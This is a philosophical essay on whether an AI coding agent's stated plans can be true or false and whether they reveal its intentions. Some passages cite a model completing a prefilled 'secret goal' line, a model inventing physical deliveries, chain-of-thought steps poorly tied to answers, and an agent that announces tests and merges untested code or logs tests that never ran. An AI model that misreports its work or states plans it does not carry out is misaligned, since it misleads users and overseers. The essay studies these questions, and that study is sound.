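# Whether an AI system's stated plans can be true or false, and whether they are evidence of what it intends

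## What a stated plan is and the three questions to ask of it

A stated plan is any sentence in which a speaker says what it will do or lists the steps it will take. Philosophers have long studied such sentences as part of the theory of intention, and AI systems now produce them too. A coding agent, a program that writes and changes software for a user, often announces its steps before taking them. The user then has to decide whether to rely on the announcement, and anyone studying the safety of such systems has to decide whether it reveals what the system is aiming at.

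Suppose a coding agent has finished changing a program and writes, "I will run the tests before I merge the change." The tests are automatic checks that the program still works, and merging adds the changed code to the version that everyone on the project shares. The agent's sentence can serve at least five different purposes.

### Five readings of one sentence

A stated plan may be a prediction that something will happen, based on evidence. An engineer who had watched the agent test its last forty changes could make the same prediction. It may express an intention without describing it, as "ouch" expresses pain. It may report an intention, as a short form of "I intend to run the tests", which describes the speaker's present state. It may be a promise to a user who asked the agent to be careful. Or it may be an item in a list of steps, in which case "run tests, then merge" would have worked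 just as well.

A plan's wording alone does not settle what kind of statement it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Philosophers call what varies here the force of the utterance and distinguish it from the content, which stays the same. Cohen, an early critic, thought the notion of force superfluous because, if someone uses "I will read that novel" to promise, the promise is already implicit in the meaning. The encyclopedia replies that a sleeper who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" has promised nothing, despite uttering the formula for promising. The force of an utterance therefore also depends on facts about the speaker and the occasion, and with a coding agent those are the facts in doubt.

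The philosopher Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, tried to distinguish predicting from expressing an intention by the justification a speaker could give when asked "Why?" Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, works through her example, "I am going to fail this exam". A student who answers "I've failed every other one in this class" is giving evidence, so the sentence was a prediction, whereas one who answers "I really want to annoy my parents" is giving a reason for failing, so the sentence expressed an intention. The answer "Because I always do what I want" also looks like evidence, but Speaks points out that it only works as evidence if the student already intends to fail.

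In principle, we can use the same question to classify the coding agent's sentence. The answer "Because this project blocks any merge without a test run" supports a prediction, while "Because a broken merge would hold up the whole team" gives a reason for running the tests. But a language model can fluently produce either answer when a user asks, so the answer also has to be interpreted.

The readings also differ in what has gone wrong if the agent merges the change untested.

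| Reading | What has gone wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction | The forecast was false |
| Expression of intention | The agent did not follow through, or never had the intention |
| Report of intention | Possibly nothing, if the agent had the intention when it wrote the sentence |
| Promise | The agent broke its word, whatever it intended |
| Item in a list of steps | A step is missing from what the agent did |

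### Belief, intention and direction of fit

To believe something is to take it to be true. People can believe something without having it in mind: most believe that the sun will rise tomorrow but seldom think about it. To intend to do something is, roughly, to be set on doing it, though philosophers dispute whether this includes believing that one will do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates three uses of the word: intention for the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. Stated plans concern intention for the future, which can exist before any action. For example, someone can intend to review a book before opening it.

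Anscombe's best-known illustration of the contrast with belief is a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. At the checkout the two lists may match word for word, but they serve different purposes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

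Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief is wrong if it doesn't match the world, whereas an intention is fulfilled by changing the world to match it. Coding agents, for example, keep both logs and plans. If no tests ran, the log entry "tests passed at 14:02" should be corrected, but the plan item "run the tests" should be carried out, not deleted.

"I will run the tests" is puzzling because it is worded like a description, as the detective's list is, but on most readings it is meant to guide action, as the shopper's list is. The Stanford entry on intention notes that the ordinary way to express an intention, "I am going to do A", looks just like an assertion of a belief about the future.

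Direction of fit is a useful label, but philosophers disagree about how much it explains. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) oppose defining belief and desire by it. Statements about the future expose one weakness. Whether a forecast or an intention fails, the world has turned out differently from how the speaker said or intended it would. Saying that the fault lies with the forecast in one case and the conduct in the other partly restates the distinction. A firmer difference is that an intention is supposed to bring about the thing intended. If someone else hoists my arm with a rope and pulley, my arm has gone up, but my intention to raise it remains unfulfilled. Likewise, if a colleague's script happens to test the change overnight, a forecast that the change would be tested has come true, but the agent has not carried out its plan to test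 it.

### Truth, sincerity and evidence

A reader can ask three questions about the agent's sentence. Can it be true or false? Is it sincere? Is it evidence of what the agent intends? In ordinary conversation we tend to answer all three at once, so it is easy to treat them as one question.

A statement is truth-apt if it can be true or false, even if no one can find out which. Predictions are truth-apt. Whether expressions of intention are truth-apt is disputed, and that question has its own tests.

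A stated plan is sincere if the speaker has the intention it expresses. Speech acts express states of mind, such as belief in the case of an assertion and intention in the case of a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a speech act as sincere only if the speaker is in the state it expresses. "I promise to read *Middlemarch*, but I have no intention of doing so" sounds absurd because the speaker denies having the intention that the promise expresses. An insincere promise is still a promise, and it still binds the person who made it.

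A statement is evidence of an intention if the speaker is more likely to make it with that intention than without it. This means that statements and intentions are correlated over many cases, and the speaker's honesty is only one possible cause of that correlation.

Truth, sincerity and evidential value can each be present without the others. A thermometer reading is usually good evidence of the temperature, although a thermometer has no beliefs and so cannot be sincere. Someone who says "It's raining" to test a microphone in a windowless room may happen to say something true, but they haven't asserted it, and a listener learns nothing about what they believe about the weather. A sincere plan may fail because the test server is down. An insincere plan may come true, as when an agent writes "I will run the tests" without intending to, then runs them because the project's software blocks merging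 without them. Anscombe drew the same distinction when she said that "I will do A" can be false either because it is a lie or because the speaker does not carry out the intention.

A sincere statement is not always useful evidence either. If an employer requires every contractor to sign the sentence "I will test my work", many will mean it, but the careless ones will sign too, so an outsider learns little from the signatures about which contractors intend to test. Similarly, if developers have trained a coding agent to announce careful plans, its announcements may be weak evidence of what it intends, and nobody could discover this by studying their wording.

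### How a language model comes to write the sentence

A coding agent is built around a language model, which is a large network of simple computing units. Developers adjust the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, by training the model on text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. After "To be or not to", it might give the highest probability to "be". To write a sentence, the software selects a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The agent writes "I will run the tests" this way, and each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it.

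A network turns tokens into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce its output. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations differ for every text. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

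Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system cannot intend anything because it predicts tokens. A system's training objective does not fully describe what the system does, and developers go on to train these models for purposes other than prediction. This argument does not show that any model has intentions, only that predicting tokens does not rule them out.

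Developers first train a model on enormous quantities of text. The result, called a base model, continues any document plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into a product by training it further on examples of good responses, and then on people's rankings of its outputs. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic, stresses that this training takes the form of a dialogue between a user and a character labelled the Assistant, whose lines the model supplies. It proposes that the model learns to simulate many characters from the text it is first trained on, and that post-training selects and refines the Assistant.

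On that account, the "I" in "I will run the tests" comes from the character the model has learned to write. Some of what the Assistant says about itself reflects decisions by its developers, who could train it to deny having emotions or to give a stock answer when asked about them. Some is left over from human writing. Marks and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and would deliver products in person. The delivery was worded like any other plan, but the system had no means of carrying it out.

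In another example, the researchers began Claude's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Dangerous machines in writing about AI often have the goal of maximising paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal, and much more likely that the model supplied the secret that an AI character would typically have. The opening words also presupposed a secret, so the completion is poor evidence of a goal, even though it reads like a confession.

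Private reasoning of this kind is called a chain of thought, which is text that a model writes before its answer or action. Developers train many current models to produce it because it lets the models solve problems too long for a single pass through the network. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct, which counts against automatically treating a chain of thought as the thinking behind the answer. Marks and colleagues leave open whether models treat it as the Assistant's thinking or as scratch work for producing the Assistant's lines.

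An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions. The model writes a command, other software executes it, and the result is added to the text from which the model continues. A stated plan can therefore influence later actions, a role it lacks in a one-off chat. If the model writes "I will run the tests before I merge the change", that sentence stays in the text and can make a test command more probable, much as a shopping list guides what a shopper picks up. Experiments are needed to find out whether it has that effect in a given system.

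### Who the speaker is

If a stated plan is sincere only when the speaker has the intention it expresses, then judging its sincerity requires identifying the speaker. The coding agent's "I" could refer to several things.

The plan could belong to the model, but the same weights serve many users at once, and some of them may have told their agents to skip the tests. It could also belong to the Assistant, which Marks and colleagues regard as something like a character in a story. They think it is sensible to ascribe beliefs and goals to the character even where ascribing them to the network would be problematic. They are unsure whether the network also has goals of its own. It may only work out what the Assistant would do, as a simulator would. Or it may play the Assistant to further its own goals, in which case what even a completely sincere Assistant says would be a poor guide to what the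 system will eventually do.

There is some evidence that the Assistant character corresponds to something inside the network. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this default persona to a direction in the space of a model's activations. Deliberate prompting could push a model away from the Assistant end of that direction, and some ordinary conversations let it drift. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compared the Assistant with other voices and found that four role-played personas kept a substantial core of the Assistant's features, while characters in stories did not. So a plan from an agent playing a gruff senior engineer may still be largely the Assistant's. But if the user asks for a short story and a programmer in it says "I will run the tests", that line is no reason to expect the model to run any.

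A third candidate is the running instance, the process handling this user's task. The philosopher Chalmers argues for something close to this in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He holds that users deal with "quasi-agents", virtual entities that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are tied to the memory of a conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out the reasoning, which works by elimination. The interlocutor can't be the weights, because they are only numbers and compute nothing by themselves. It can't be a particular set of chips, because providers spread each chat over several processors and move it between them without the user noticing. It also can't be one continuous run of one model, because a provider can switch models mid-conversation and the user's interlocutor seems to survive. The remaining option is the thread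 of conversation itself.

In the running example, the provider might switch models after the agent has announced its plan. The new model would then receive the plan as part of the text, though it didn't write it. If the session instead ends and a new one begins without the old text, then on Chalmers's view the speaker that made the plan is no longer there to carry it out.

The company that built the model also makes statements about the agent, though usually different ones. When the company writes in its documentation that the agent tests changes before merging them, people there are making a prediction or a promise, and customers can ask them about it. When the agent writes the sentence, the company has shaped the wording through training but has not asserted anything about this particular change. This weakens the promise reading most, because some speech acts fail when the speaker lacks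 the standing to perform them. A passer-by who declares a ship named, for example, has not named it. Whether the agent's "I will" commits anyone to running the tests therefore depends partly on what authority the company or the user has given it, and examining its activations would not settle the question.

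## Deciding whether a stated plan can be true or false

A sentence is truth-apt if it could be true or false, even if it is currently neither. Hengst's (2022) *Expressing Moral Belief*, a thesis on whether sentences such as "murder is wrong" can be true, gives the example of a man who is borderline bald. "He is bald" may be neither true nor false, but it would be one or the other if he had clearly more or clearly less hair, so it is truth-apt. "Ouch" and "Close the window!" are not truth-apt, because nothing that could happen would make either of them true. The coding agent's "I will run the tests before I merge the change" seems more like "He is bald" than like "Ouch", and philosophers have ways of testing whether it is truth-apt.

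### Four tests

Each test puts the sentence inside a larger sentence or an argument. We can negate it ("I will not run the tests before I merge the change") or put "it is true that" in front of it. We can suppose it in an "if" clause, where English prefers the present tense, as in "If I run the tests before I merge, the job will take at least ten minutes." We can also use it as a premise, since that conditional and "I will run the tests before I merge" together imply that the job will take at least ten minutes. Commands fail such tests. For example, "It is true that run the tests" isn't grammatical English.

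A prediction passes all four. If an engineer predicts that the agent will test, someone can deny that prediction, suppose it or reason from it without changing its content.

A report of intention also passes, but with odd results. Its negation, "I do not intend to run the tests", is true even of an agent that has never considered the matter, whereas "I will not run the tests" usually expresses a decision against testing. The argument about the ten minutes also fails if its premise is "I intend to run the tests", because the agent may intend to run them and still finish the job in two minutes if the test server is down. The argument works only if its premise is about the testing itself, which is a reason to doubt that "I will run the tests" is simply short for "I intend to run the tests".

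The words used to express an intention can be embedded in a larger sentence, such as a conditional. They keep their content there but lose their force, so the speaker no longer expresses the intention. Someone who says "If I run the tests before I merge, the job will take at least ten minutes" has not voiced an intention to do anything. Likewise, someone who says "If I promise to run the tests, the user will relax" has not promised anything.

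The list item "Run tests, then merge" fails all four tests as written, but that doesn't settle whether it can be true or false. Oppy points out in *Minimalism, Fiction and Ethical Truth* that a shortened sentence can lack the right grammar and still be true or false. Written out in full, the item passes the tests if it is a shortened forecast, but it remains an instruction if the agent is telling itself what to do.

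| Reading | Negation | "It is true that" | "If" clause | Valid argument | What would make it true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | The agent runs the tests, with no merge before then |
| Expression of intention | Wording passes, but voices the opposite intention | Wording passes | Wording passes, but voices no intention | Passes if the content is the same in both premises | Disputed: running the tests first, or nothing |
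| Report of intention | Passes as "I do not intend to" | Passes | Passes as "if I intend to" | Passes only for what follows from the intention | The agent has the intention when it writes the sentence |
| Promise | Content passes | Content passes | Content passes, but nobody promises anything | Content passes | Nothing makes the act of promising true; running the tests first makes its content true |
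| Item in a list of steps | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Nothing, unless the list is a shortened forecast |

The word "before" can make it unclear whether the forecast in the first row is true if the agent never merges. If the agent runs the tests and doesn't merge because they fail, few people would call the forecast false. But if it abandons the job without testing or merging, a strict reader will call the forecast false, while a lenient one will take it to have meant "I won't merge without testing" and call it true. Anyone who scores an agent's statements against its logs has to decide in advance how to treat such cases.

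### Is the right grammar enough?

Some philosophers, called minimalists about truth-aptness, think a sentence needs to do little more than pass tests like these to be truth-apt. Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, holds that aptitude for truth goes with "surface assertoric content" and is not a deep property that a sentence might turn out to lack. Hengst traces the usual formulation to Boghossian and Wright, who each gave two conditions. The sentence must have the right syntax, so that "not", "if" and "believes that" can apply to it, and its use must be disciplined, meaning that there are standards for using it correctly. Minimalism about truth is a different view, which holds that there is little more to know about truth than that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

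The agent's sentence would then count as something that can be true or false, because it has the required grammar and English speakers have standards for using it. For instance, they would object if someone said it knowing that the project had no tests. We could reach this conclusion without a theory of intention.

But some sentences meet both conditions and still cannot be true or false. In a counterexample that Hengst takes from Dreier, English speakers adopt "Bob is hiyo" as a way of accosting Bob. The sentence has the same grammar as "Bob is tall" and a clear rule for its use, which is to say it only to accost Bob. The syntactic condition also excludes some sentences that can be true. If a language had only simple sentences like "grass is green", with no "not" or "if", its speakers could still say true things.

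It is also unclear which standards of use should count. Hengst discusses the sentence "Bob will shut the door". One rule is to say it only if you believe that Bob will shut the door. In many situations, another rule is to say it only if you intend to get him to shut it. Only the rule about belief seems related to truth. "I will run the tests" has a similar pair of rules, one about the speaker's beliefs and one about the speaker's intentions.

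Jackson, Oppy and Smith (1994), in *Minimalism and truth aptness*, made the link with belief a requirement for truth-aptness. They took no side on whether truth is minimal, but denied that truth-aptness is. Wright had accepted that anyone who makes a sincere assertion has a belief whose content the sentence captures. They concluded from this that a truth-apt sentence must be one that people can use to give the content of a belief, which grammar can't guarantee. "Bob is hiyo", used to accost Bob, isn't truth-apt because one can accost him sincerely without believing anything in particular. Holton later used an analogy to support separating truth from truth-aptness. Even if there were nothing deep about being a winning lottery ticket, there would still be a substantial difference between lottery tickets and other things.

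One could resist the new requirement by making belief minimal as well. If "belief" just means whatever state a truth-apt sentence expresses, the requirement excludes nothing. *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism* (Simpson 2017) discusses how, when minimalism spreads in this way from truth to representation and belief, it becomes hard to say what separates the rival views. Divers and Miller accused Smith of sliding between a minimal and a more demanding notion of belief. Smith answered that there is only one notion, and that we need a theory of the mind to apply the requirement. This seems right, since beliefs also respond to evidence, and a state that never did so would be a poor candidate for belief however we worded the sentence expressing it.

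### What the theory of intention adds

Deciding whether a stated plan can be true or false also requires a theory of intention. The English sentence "I will run the tests" has an established use as a prediction, so it meets the requirement that Jackson, Oppy and Smith set. That leaves open whether someone who uses it to express an intention also says something true or false.

Whether a stated plan can be true or false depends on whether intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Cognitivism about intention is the view that it does. On the strong version, the belief is part of the intention, so anyone who voices the intention also voices the belief. On the weak version, the belief always accompanies the intention without being part of it. The weak version may also be enough for a stated plan to express the belief. Hengst's definition is roughly that a sentence expresses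 a state if speakers conventionally use it for a speech act that is sincere only when they are in that state. If weak cognitivism is true, nobody can sincerely voice an intention without having the belief. If cognitivism is false, people can sincerely say "I will run the tests" without believing that they will, and in that use the sentence may not meet Hengst's definition for expressing a belief.

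The coding agent's stated plan can be true or false even if the agent has no beliefs, because it writes in English and the conventions of English speakers determine what its sentences can express. A fortune cookie slip that reads "You will travel soon" can be true even though the machine that printed it believes nothing. The agent's "I" does need to refer to something, which could be the model, the Assistant character or the running instance. The choice makes little difference for "I will run the tests", because the same test run would make the sentence true whichever one "I" refers to. It could make a large difference for "I intend to run the tests", because one of them might have intentions while another has none.

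### Voicing an intention without asserting anything

An avowal is a statement about one's own present state of mind, such as "I'd like an espresso" or "I have a splitting headache". Expressivists about avowals hold that, although avowals look like reports, they voice the state directly, much as a groan voices pain. They point out that people don't usually need evidence for their avowals, and that others seldom challenge them. "My legs are crossed" is also about the speaker, but others can correct it more easily. If an avowal is like a groan, we can explain its authority without supposing that people have a special faculty of inner observation.

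*Why Cognitivism?*, a paper from the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, extends this view to intentions, so that "I will run the tests" expresses an intention without asserting anything. The paper offers this as a live possibility, not an established conclusion, but that is enough to show that we can't simply assume people express intentions by making assertions. People do use declarative sentences for other purposes, as when someone says "I'd like to know what time it is" to ask the time.

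The argument from first-person authority is weaker for a coding agent. We accept what people say about their own minds because we assume their statements come directly from the states they express. A language model has learned to write the same sentences from human text, and might write them even if it had no such states.

There is also a difficulty about the human case, which Anscombe raised. Suppose someone says "I'm just going to get up" and stays in bed. If a friend later asks why they didn't get up, it would be absurd to answer that the remark had nothing to do with any future event. *Why Cognitivism?* suggests that hearers may infer from the conversation that the speaker expects to act, even if that expectation isn't part of the intention. That may explain why the friend expected the speaker to get up, but the remark still seems to have been about getting up.

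### The embedding problem

A more technical difficulty arises when the stated plan appears in an "if" clause. If "I will run the tests before I merge" expresses an intention and asserts nothing when it stands alone, it must do something else in an "if" clause, where nobody is expressing an intention. But then it seems to mean different things in the two premises of the argument about the ten minutes. The argument would fail in the same way as one that used "bank" to mean a river bank in one premise and a savings bank in the other. Since the argument is plainly valid, the meaning must stay the same. Philosophers call this the embedding problem, or the Frege–Geach problem, and know it best from debates about moral language.

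Negation causes similar trouble. "I will run the tests" and "I will not run the tests" contradict each other. An intention to test and an intention not to test also clash, but the natural explanation is that the agent can't do both, and this explanation relies on the content that the expressivist wanted to leave out. An agent may also have neither intention, which neither "I will" nor "I won't" expresses.

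*Why Cognitivism?* describes Bar-On's answer, which separates the act of expressing from its product. When an agent says it will run the tests, its act expresses an intention. The sentence it produces expresses the proposition that the agent will run the tests, which can be used in "if" clauses and arguments. The answer is simple, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the sentence itself can't be true or false, and keeping only the claim that the speaker was doing something other than asserting it. This seems worthwhile for judging stated plans, because we can check the sentence against the logs without deciding what the agent was doing when it wrote it.

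In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard took statements about what to do, such as "The thing to do is to test first", to express states of planning. To give them a logic, he imagined a "hyperplan", a plan that either permits or rules out each option in every situation anyone could be in. He then paired each hyperplan *h* with each complete way the world might be, *w*. "The test server is up" stands for the set of pairs (*w*, *h*) in which the server is up in *w*, whatever *h* permits. "The thing to do is to test first" stands for the set of pairs in which *h* rules out every alternative to testing first in the agent's situation in *w*. The negation of a sentence stands for all the pairs outside that sentence's set. An argument is valid if every pair that belongs to all its premises' sets also belongs to its conclusion's set.

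This approach handles arguments that mix facts and plans. The premises "If the server is up, the thing to do is to test first" and "The server is up" entail that the thing to do is to test first, because any pair that belongs to both premises also belongs to the conclusion. We can show this without first deciding whether statements about what to do describe anything.

Gibbard regards "true" as a word for agreeing and "false" as a word for disagreeing. Hengst builds a test from this: a sentence is truth-apt if it meets the conditions of syntax and discipline and people can disagree with the state it expresses. "Bob is hiyo" now fails, because nobody can disagree with an accosting. But Hengst thinks the test still counts too many sentences as truth-apt. In an invented language where certain declarative sentences express intentions, we could disagree with the intentions, but that wouldn't seem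 to make the sentences true or false.

Suppose a coding agent says, "I will run the tests before I merge." A user who replies "No, the server is too busy" disagrees with the plan. A user who replies "No you won't, you never do" disagrees with the forecast, and only this user is calling the sentence false. Gibbard's theory concerns what to do, which is different from what the speaker will do. If the agent concludes that it should test first but then merges without testing, its conclusion may still have been right, even though its statement was false.

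Expressivists might adopt a minimal notion of truth to avoid these problems and call their sentences true, but such a notion doesn't supply the meanings of those sentences. As Hengst argues, an expressivist has to explain what a sentence means, both inside and outside an "if" clause, before minimalism can be used to determine when it is true. Schroeder (2010), in *Hard cases for combining expressivism and deflationist truth*, argues that the two views can be combined coherently and finds the more pressing difficulties in particular constructions, such as conditionals.

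### Assertives and commissives

In his 1970s classification of speech acts, the philosopher Searle distinguished assertives from commissives. Assertives, such as statements and predictions, commit the speaker to something being the case, and they can be true or false. Commissives, such as promises and vows, commit the speaker to doing something, and the speaker can keep or break them.

Under this scheme, the agent's sentence is an assertive if it is a prediction or a report of intention, and a commissive if it is a promise. A bare expression of intention is harder to classify. Someone can announce a plan without giving anybody the right to complain if it changes. Austin, who began the modern study of speech acts, listed "intend" among the commissive verbs. Searle removed it because intending is not a speech act, he said, although expressing an intention usually is.

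A commissive, such as a promise, still has content that can be true or false. "I predict that I will run the tests" and "I promise to run the tests" both concern the same future event. If an agent promises to run the tests and then merges the code without running them, the user can say both that it broke its promise and that what it told them was false. The second complaint doesn't depend on whether an AI system can make promises.

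### Whether the future is settled yet

Aristotle asked whether "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today. If it is already true, the battle can seem unavoidable. On the traditional interpretation, he concluded that such statements have no truth value until the matter is settled. The Polish logician Łukasiewicz developed this idea in the twentieth century by adding a third value between true and false. But in his system, "There will be a battle or there won't" also gets the middle value when the battle is undecided, even though that sentence seems certain. Thomason later proposed counting a statement as true if it is true in every possible future, which makes "There will be a battle or there won't" true today even though neither half is.

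Others hold that a plan is already true or false when the agent states it. If the agent says it will run the tests tomorrow and then does, they say, its statement was true today, and this no more forces the agent to run them than a log entry written afterwards does. Ordinary speech fits this view, since people say "You were right" when a forecast comes true, and seldom "You have become right".

The dispute over whether the future is open makes little difference to truth-aptness. A sentence that will be true or false tomorrow is capable of being true or false, even if it is neither today. The dispute does matter under Holton's definition, which counts a sentence as truth-apt only if it actually is true or false. If the future is open, that definition implies that "I will run the tests" is not truth-apt until something settles whether the agent will run them. Either way, evaluators should score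 the sentence after the agent has merged its changes or given up.

### Whether we intend propositions or actions

Many philosophers hold that intentions, like beliefs, have propositions as their objects. On this view, the agent intends *that it will run the tests*, which is also what an engineer predicts. Campbell (2018), in *Propositionalism about intention*, argues that most philosophers have accepted this view by default and that they should bear the burden of proof. The alternative view is that the object of an intention is something to do, such as *to run the tests*, which an agent can do or fail to do but which is neither true nor false.

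Grammar gives the alternative some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tries to put "I intend to go home" in propositional form and finds each attempt unsatisfactory. For example, "I intend that I will be going home" suggests indifference to ever arriving. Defenders of the propositional view can reply with "I intend that I will get home by going home", which is clumsy but adequate. They can also point to intentions that don't specify a particular action, such as an intention not to be hit by a car on the way.

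If intentions have actions as their objects, an expression of intention and a prediction don't automatically have the same content, even when they use the same words. We would need a further reason, such as Bar-On's distinction, to say that an agent expressing an intention has also said something true or false. The report reading is unaffected, since "I intend to run the tests" is true if the agent has that intention, whatever its object. "Run tests, then merge" is a fairly natural way to write down an intention, because it lists things to do without saying that anyone will do them.

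### Workable plans

People sometimes call a plan "right" or "correct" when they mean that it would work, that is, that the agent could carry out the steps and that they would achieve the aim. That claim can be true or false, but it is different from the claim that the agent will follow the plan. The agent may write a good procedure for testing its change to a program and then merge the change without testing anything. Or it may follow its procedure faithfully when the tests don't cover the part of the program that it changed. An evaluator who finds that the steps are valid, as researchers do in experiments on agents' planning, has learned something about the agent's competence but still doesn't know whether the agent will take those steps.

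### Statements that nobody can check

The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s held that a statement about the world can be true or false only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Ayer, who brought this principle of verification to English readers in 1936, gave the example of mountains on the far side of the moon. Nobody could then go and look, but everyone knew what kind of observation would settle the matter. So Ayer would not have rejected a statement merely because outsiders lacked access to the evidence. "I intend to run the tests" would have been a harder case for him if it described a state that made no difference to anything observable. A verificationist would have to translate it into statements about what the agent does or would do, which would make the report of intention a kind of prediction.

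Philosophers largely gave up the verification principle because they could not find a version that worked. Strict versions made the laws of nature meaningless, since no finite number of observations can conclusively verify them. Looser versions counted almost any statement as meaningful, and Church showed in 1949 that Ayer's revised version had this problem. The principle also seemed to fail its own test, since it is neither a definition that everyone accepts nor something observation could confirm.

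A related but more careful view survived. According to Wright's *Replies* (2012), Dummett hoped that disputes about realism would come down to whether a statement's content lies in the conditions under which it is true or in what would prove it. Wright's own minimalism, according to *The Truth about Deflationism* (1995), treats "is true" and "is warrantedly assertible" as setting the same norms for speakers.

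Oppy argues against making truth depend on warrant. Adapted to the coding agent, the argument starts from the sentence "The agent ran the tests on Tuesday, and nobody will ever have reason to believe that it did." This could be true if, for example, someone had wiped the logs. Yet nobody could have good reason to assert it, because any reason to believe the first half would make the second half false. If truth required the possibility of warrant, every sentence of this form would be false, so whatever happens, someone at some time would have reason to believe it happened, which is absurd. Wright replies that the argument needs talk of warrant, and that such talk does not belong to the areas where truth might depend on warrant, such as morals and comedy. Oppy finds this implausible even for morals. The reply is even less plausible for talk about what agents do and intend, where people regularly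 discuss their evidence.

When a company writes that its agent "aims to leave every project in working order", the statement can be false even if no outsider can check it, and the people who wrote it may know that it is false. But if language models are borderline cases of things that intend, a statement such as "The agent intends to run the tests" may be neither true nor false, like "He is bald" said of a man with thinning hair. Access to the company's records would not settle whether the agent intends to run the tests, just as counting the man's hairs would not settle whether he is bald.

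## Arguments that intending to do something includes believing one will do it

Cognitivism about intention is the view that intending to do something includes believing one will do it. If it is true, users can check an AI system's stated plan by asking for a forecast. Suppose a coding agent writes, "I will run the tests before I merge the change", but when asked how likely that is, answers "About one in five." If cognitivism is true, the agent either lacks the intention it voiced or has given a forecast it doesn't believe. Otherwise, the plan and the forecast can both be sincere. Defenders of cognitivism argue for it from the way people voice intentions, the way they know their own actions, and the demands of rationality.

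### What cognitivists disagree about

A person can believe that they will do something, such as trip over a step, without intending to do it. Strong cognitivists, who hold that the belief is at least part of the intention, therefore have to say which beliefs about one's own future conduct count as intentions or parts of them.

In the 1970s, Harman first proposed that an intention is a conclusion of practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. But people seem to form some intentions on the spur of the moment, for no particular reason. According to the Stanford entry on intention, Harman later described an intention by its role instead of its origin, as a belief that can guide and motivate action through practical thought. Setiya has defended a similar view.

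Velleman defined an intention as an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. The person must also have the expectation because they want it to come true, and the expectation must represent itself as being of this kind. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, explains why the definition mentions desire by describing an insomniac who expects to lie awake and knows that this expectation keeps him awake. He doesn't intend to stay awake, though we might say that he did if he had the expectation because he wanted to stay awake. Velleman originally thought that people act on such expectations because they want to know what they are doing, and doing what they expected is a way to know it. Bratman objected that the same desire should then move someone who expects to trip over a step to trip over it.

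In the simplest version, Marušić and Schwenkler's *Intending is Believing* argues that intending to do something is just believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. In Anscombe's example, a student says she is going to fail an exam. She might expect to fail because the exam is hard, or she might decide to fail because it is hard, perhaps to prove a point. She bases the same belief on the exam's difficulty in both cases, but only in the second does that difficulty make failing seem worthwhile to her. Marušić and Schwenkler can allow for spur-of-the-moment intentions because their account doesn't require conscious deliberation. It is enough that we can sensibly ask what the point of the action is, even if the answer is "No reason."

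Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, argues that an intention is a prediction a person makes from evidence alone, without a special kind of reasoning, and that desires are also beliefs of some kind. On this view, someone who predicts that they will eat a burrito for lunch infers the most likely cause, which is that they will walk to the food truck and buy one. They keep inferring causes, eventually unconsciously, until they predict how their muscles are about to contract, and those predictions make the muscles contract.

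An obvious difficulty is that people can foresee movements they don't intend. If a scientist is about to stimulate the muscles in my arm, I can predict the twitch without intending it. Ratoff answers that an intention is more complicated than the prediction "I will do A". It is the prediction that I will do A intentionally because this very prediction causes me to, whereas I expect the scientist to cause the twitch. If Ratoff is right, a system that only made predictions could still have intentions, provided that some of its predictions were about its own conduct and controlled that conduct in the right way.

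Weak cognitivists hold that the belief only accompanies the intention. Two of them, Grice and Davis, thought that people infer the belief. They notice that they want, or "will", to do something, and conclude that they are going to do it. The Stanford entry objects that, on this account, the desire alone produces the action, while the belief only reflects what is happening.

In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark defends a weak version without the inference. Clark argues that nobody can intend to do something without believing that they will do it, but that the belief isn't part of the intention, just as a planet must orbit a star that isn't part of the planet. If I intend to sleep in the parlour and end up in the attic, my belief about where I would sleep was false, but it would be as odd to call my intention false as to call a preference for the parlour false. Marušić and Schwenkler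 agree that this would be odd but explain it differently. They say that to challenge an intention in a way the person has to take seriously, we argue that the action isn't worth doing, and we don't normally call that showing something to be false.

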